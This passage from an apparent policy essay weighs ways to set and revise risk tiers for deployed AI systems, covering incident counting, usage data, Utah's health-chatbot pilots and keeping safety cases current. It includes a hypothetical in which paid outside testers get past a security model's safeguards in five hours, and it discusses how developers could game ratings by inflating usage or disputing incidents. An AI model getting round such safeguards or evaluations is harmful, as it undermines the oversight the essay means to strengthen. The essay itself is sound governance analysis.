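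Under the raise-only design, a good record never earns a lower tier, and popular systems tend to move into higher ones. The health chatbot put 1 in 500,000 of its users in hospital. A rival with 100,000 users and five hospital cases would be 25 times as dangerous per user but would stay in tier 1. The body could fix this by considering the rate as well as the total, much as NCCI accounts for an employer's payroll. It could also let old incidents expire, as they do in workers' insurance, and lower the tier if better tests showed that the original rating was too high.

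The two-way design rewards developers for a good record, but the security model's 30 days show how easily they could earn that reward. A minimum period, like the minimum weeks in Utah's pilot, would help. The body should also count only relevant use. A million requests for help with spreadsheets provide almost no evidence about hacking, whereas 1,000 failed attempts to misuse the model provide some evidence about its safeguards. Since clean records are such weak evidence about catastrophes, the body could also refuse to lower a tier it assigned because of a possible catastrophe.

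Separate scales, like those for an earthquake's magnitude and intensity, lose less information than a single rating. However, developers can't tell from two numbers what to do, and readers may average them. The chatbot's average is 2, which hides the harm it has done. The body could address this by attaching different safeguards to each scale. It could require protection against theft of the weights and limits on who can use the model when the capability rating is high, and changes to the product, such as having a nurse check certain advice, when the harm rating is high.

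A single tier can also lead developers to guard against the wrong risk. If the chatbot moves to tier 3 and that tier's safeguards are mostly about theft, its developer will spend money protecting the weights while patients keep getting bad advice.

Splitting by harm avoids that problem, but someone has to decide whether to rate each harm by capability or by observed damage. Cyberattacks could fit either category, because break-ins at small firms are frequent and an attack that disabled a national power grid would be a catastrophe. A developer might argue that its model poses only the frequent kind of danger, so its rating should depend on observed damage. One answer is to classify each harm by its worst plausible case and rate it by capability if a single event could cause mass deaths or irreversible harm. The same model could then have one tier for fraud and small break-ins and another for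 attacks on infrastructure.

A damage-based tier for frequent harms also doesn't protect the first victims. To address this, each system could start at the average tier for similar products, much as insurers treat new businesses. A new health chatbot would start with the safeguards that other health chatbots have turned out to need.

### Who keeps the exposure data?

Every design except raise-only requires data on how much people use a system, and raise-only requires it too if the body wants to compare rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information for monitoring AI after release into three categories: where companies have integrated a model and how much they use it, how people use the resulting applications, and what effects and incidents follow. No single organisation is likely to hold all of this. The developer can count requests to its servers, but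 the company that built a health app knows more about its patients, and a hospital may be the only one to see a resulting injury.

Developers could publish more of the usage data they have. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them partly on how open they are about the amount and nature of use, and includes seven new indicators on monitoring after release. But published usage totals are not enough if a developer can lower its own tier by exaggerating them.

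Workers' insurance discourages such exaggeration. An employer that overstated its payroll would make its accident rate look better, but it would also pay a higher basic premium. A small fee per million uses could give AI developers a similar reason not to inflate their usage figures. Auditors could also compare those figures with billing records, although these would not cover free users or open-weight models. For open-weight models, it is safest to treat exposure as unknown and not lower the tier.

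An independent body should probably hold the data, as NCCI does for insurers. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla shows a way to protect privacy. It lets the company share patients' data with the state and with auditors the state has vetted, but requires it to remove identifying details from individual records it shares for outside checks. It also bars the company from selling the data and from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the system's output.

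### What counts as an incident?

A rating body has to define an incident before it starts counting, or developers will dispute every case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) examines the gaps between how frameworks define, monitor and report incidents, and proposes a common reporting template as a starting point. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, there is also no agreed way to compare incident data over time.

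In Utah's Legion pilot, monthly reports must include complaints and adverse outcomes as well as how often clinicians disagreed with the chatbot. In the state's Doctronic pilot, reviewers score each disagreement for its risk to the patient. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the cases so far range from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the AI was wrong, but scoring it gives officials evidence they can act on before a patient is hurt.

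The rating body could require a confirmed incident before raising a system's tier, but let a credible suspicion stop it from lowering the tier. Developers would then have a reason to help resolve suspicious cases quickly. Near misses could count at reduced weight, as medical-only claims do in workers' compensation ratings, and hiding one could carry a much larger penalty than reporting it.

Many minor complaints can also reveal a problem that no single complaint would. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individuals' reports to evaluate a system after release. If 300 patients separately reported that the health chatbot had told them to stop taking a medicine, the pattern would be worth investigating even if none of them went to hospital. The number of reports alone could not set a tier, though, because people can organise complaint campaigns.

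### Keeping a safety case up to date

For catastrophic harms, new evidence may be more useful for checking the reasons behind a rating than for recalculating a damage rate. Developers can present those reasons in a safety case, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting. The paper proposes that safety cases and frontier safety policies should each inform revisions of the other.

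Several recent papers treat a safety case as something developers must keep revising. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls it an ongoing process because attackers find new jailbreaks and other parts of an attack may become easier. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests studying how to use measurements taken after release to update the probability that a case is sound.

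Suppose the safety case for the security model depends on the claim that even an expert would need 40 hours to get past its safeguards. The developer pays outsiders to try, and one succeeds in five hours without harming anyone. The damage record stays the same, but an important part of the safety case has failed. If the rating rules had listed this result in advance, the developer would have to restrict access until it had repaired the safeguards and tested them again.

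Companies have been vaguer than this. Google's policy allowed for updates to its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praised the idea but recommended more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without that detail, a developer can decide after almost any incident that its safety case still holds.

Updating a safety case continuously would be hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that live systems produce too much evidence for people to process, and that developers lack both the tools to revise the arguments automatically and shared standards for trustworthy data. A developer could start with the few claims that would change the tier if they were false, and choose one measurement for each.
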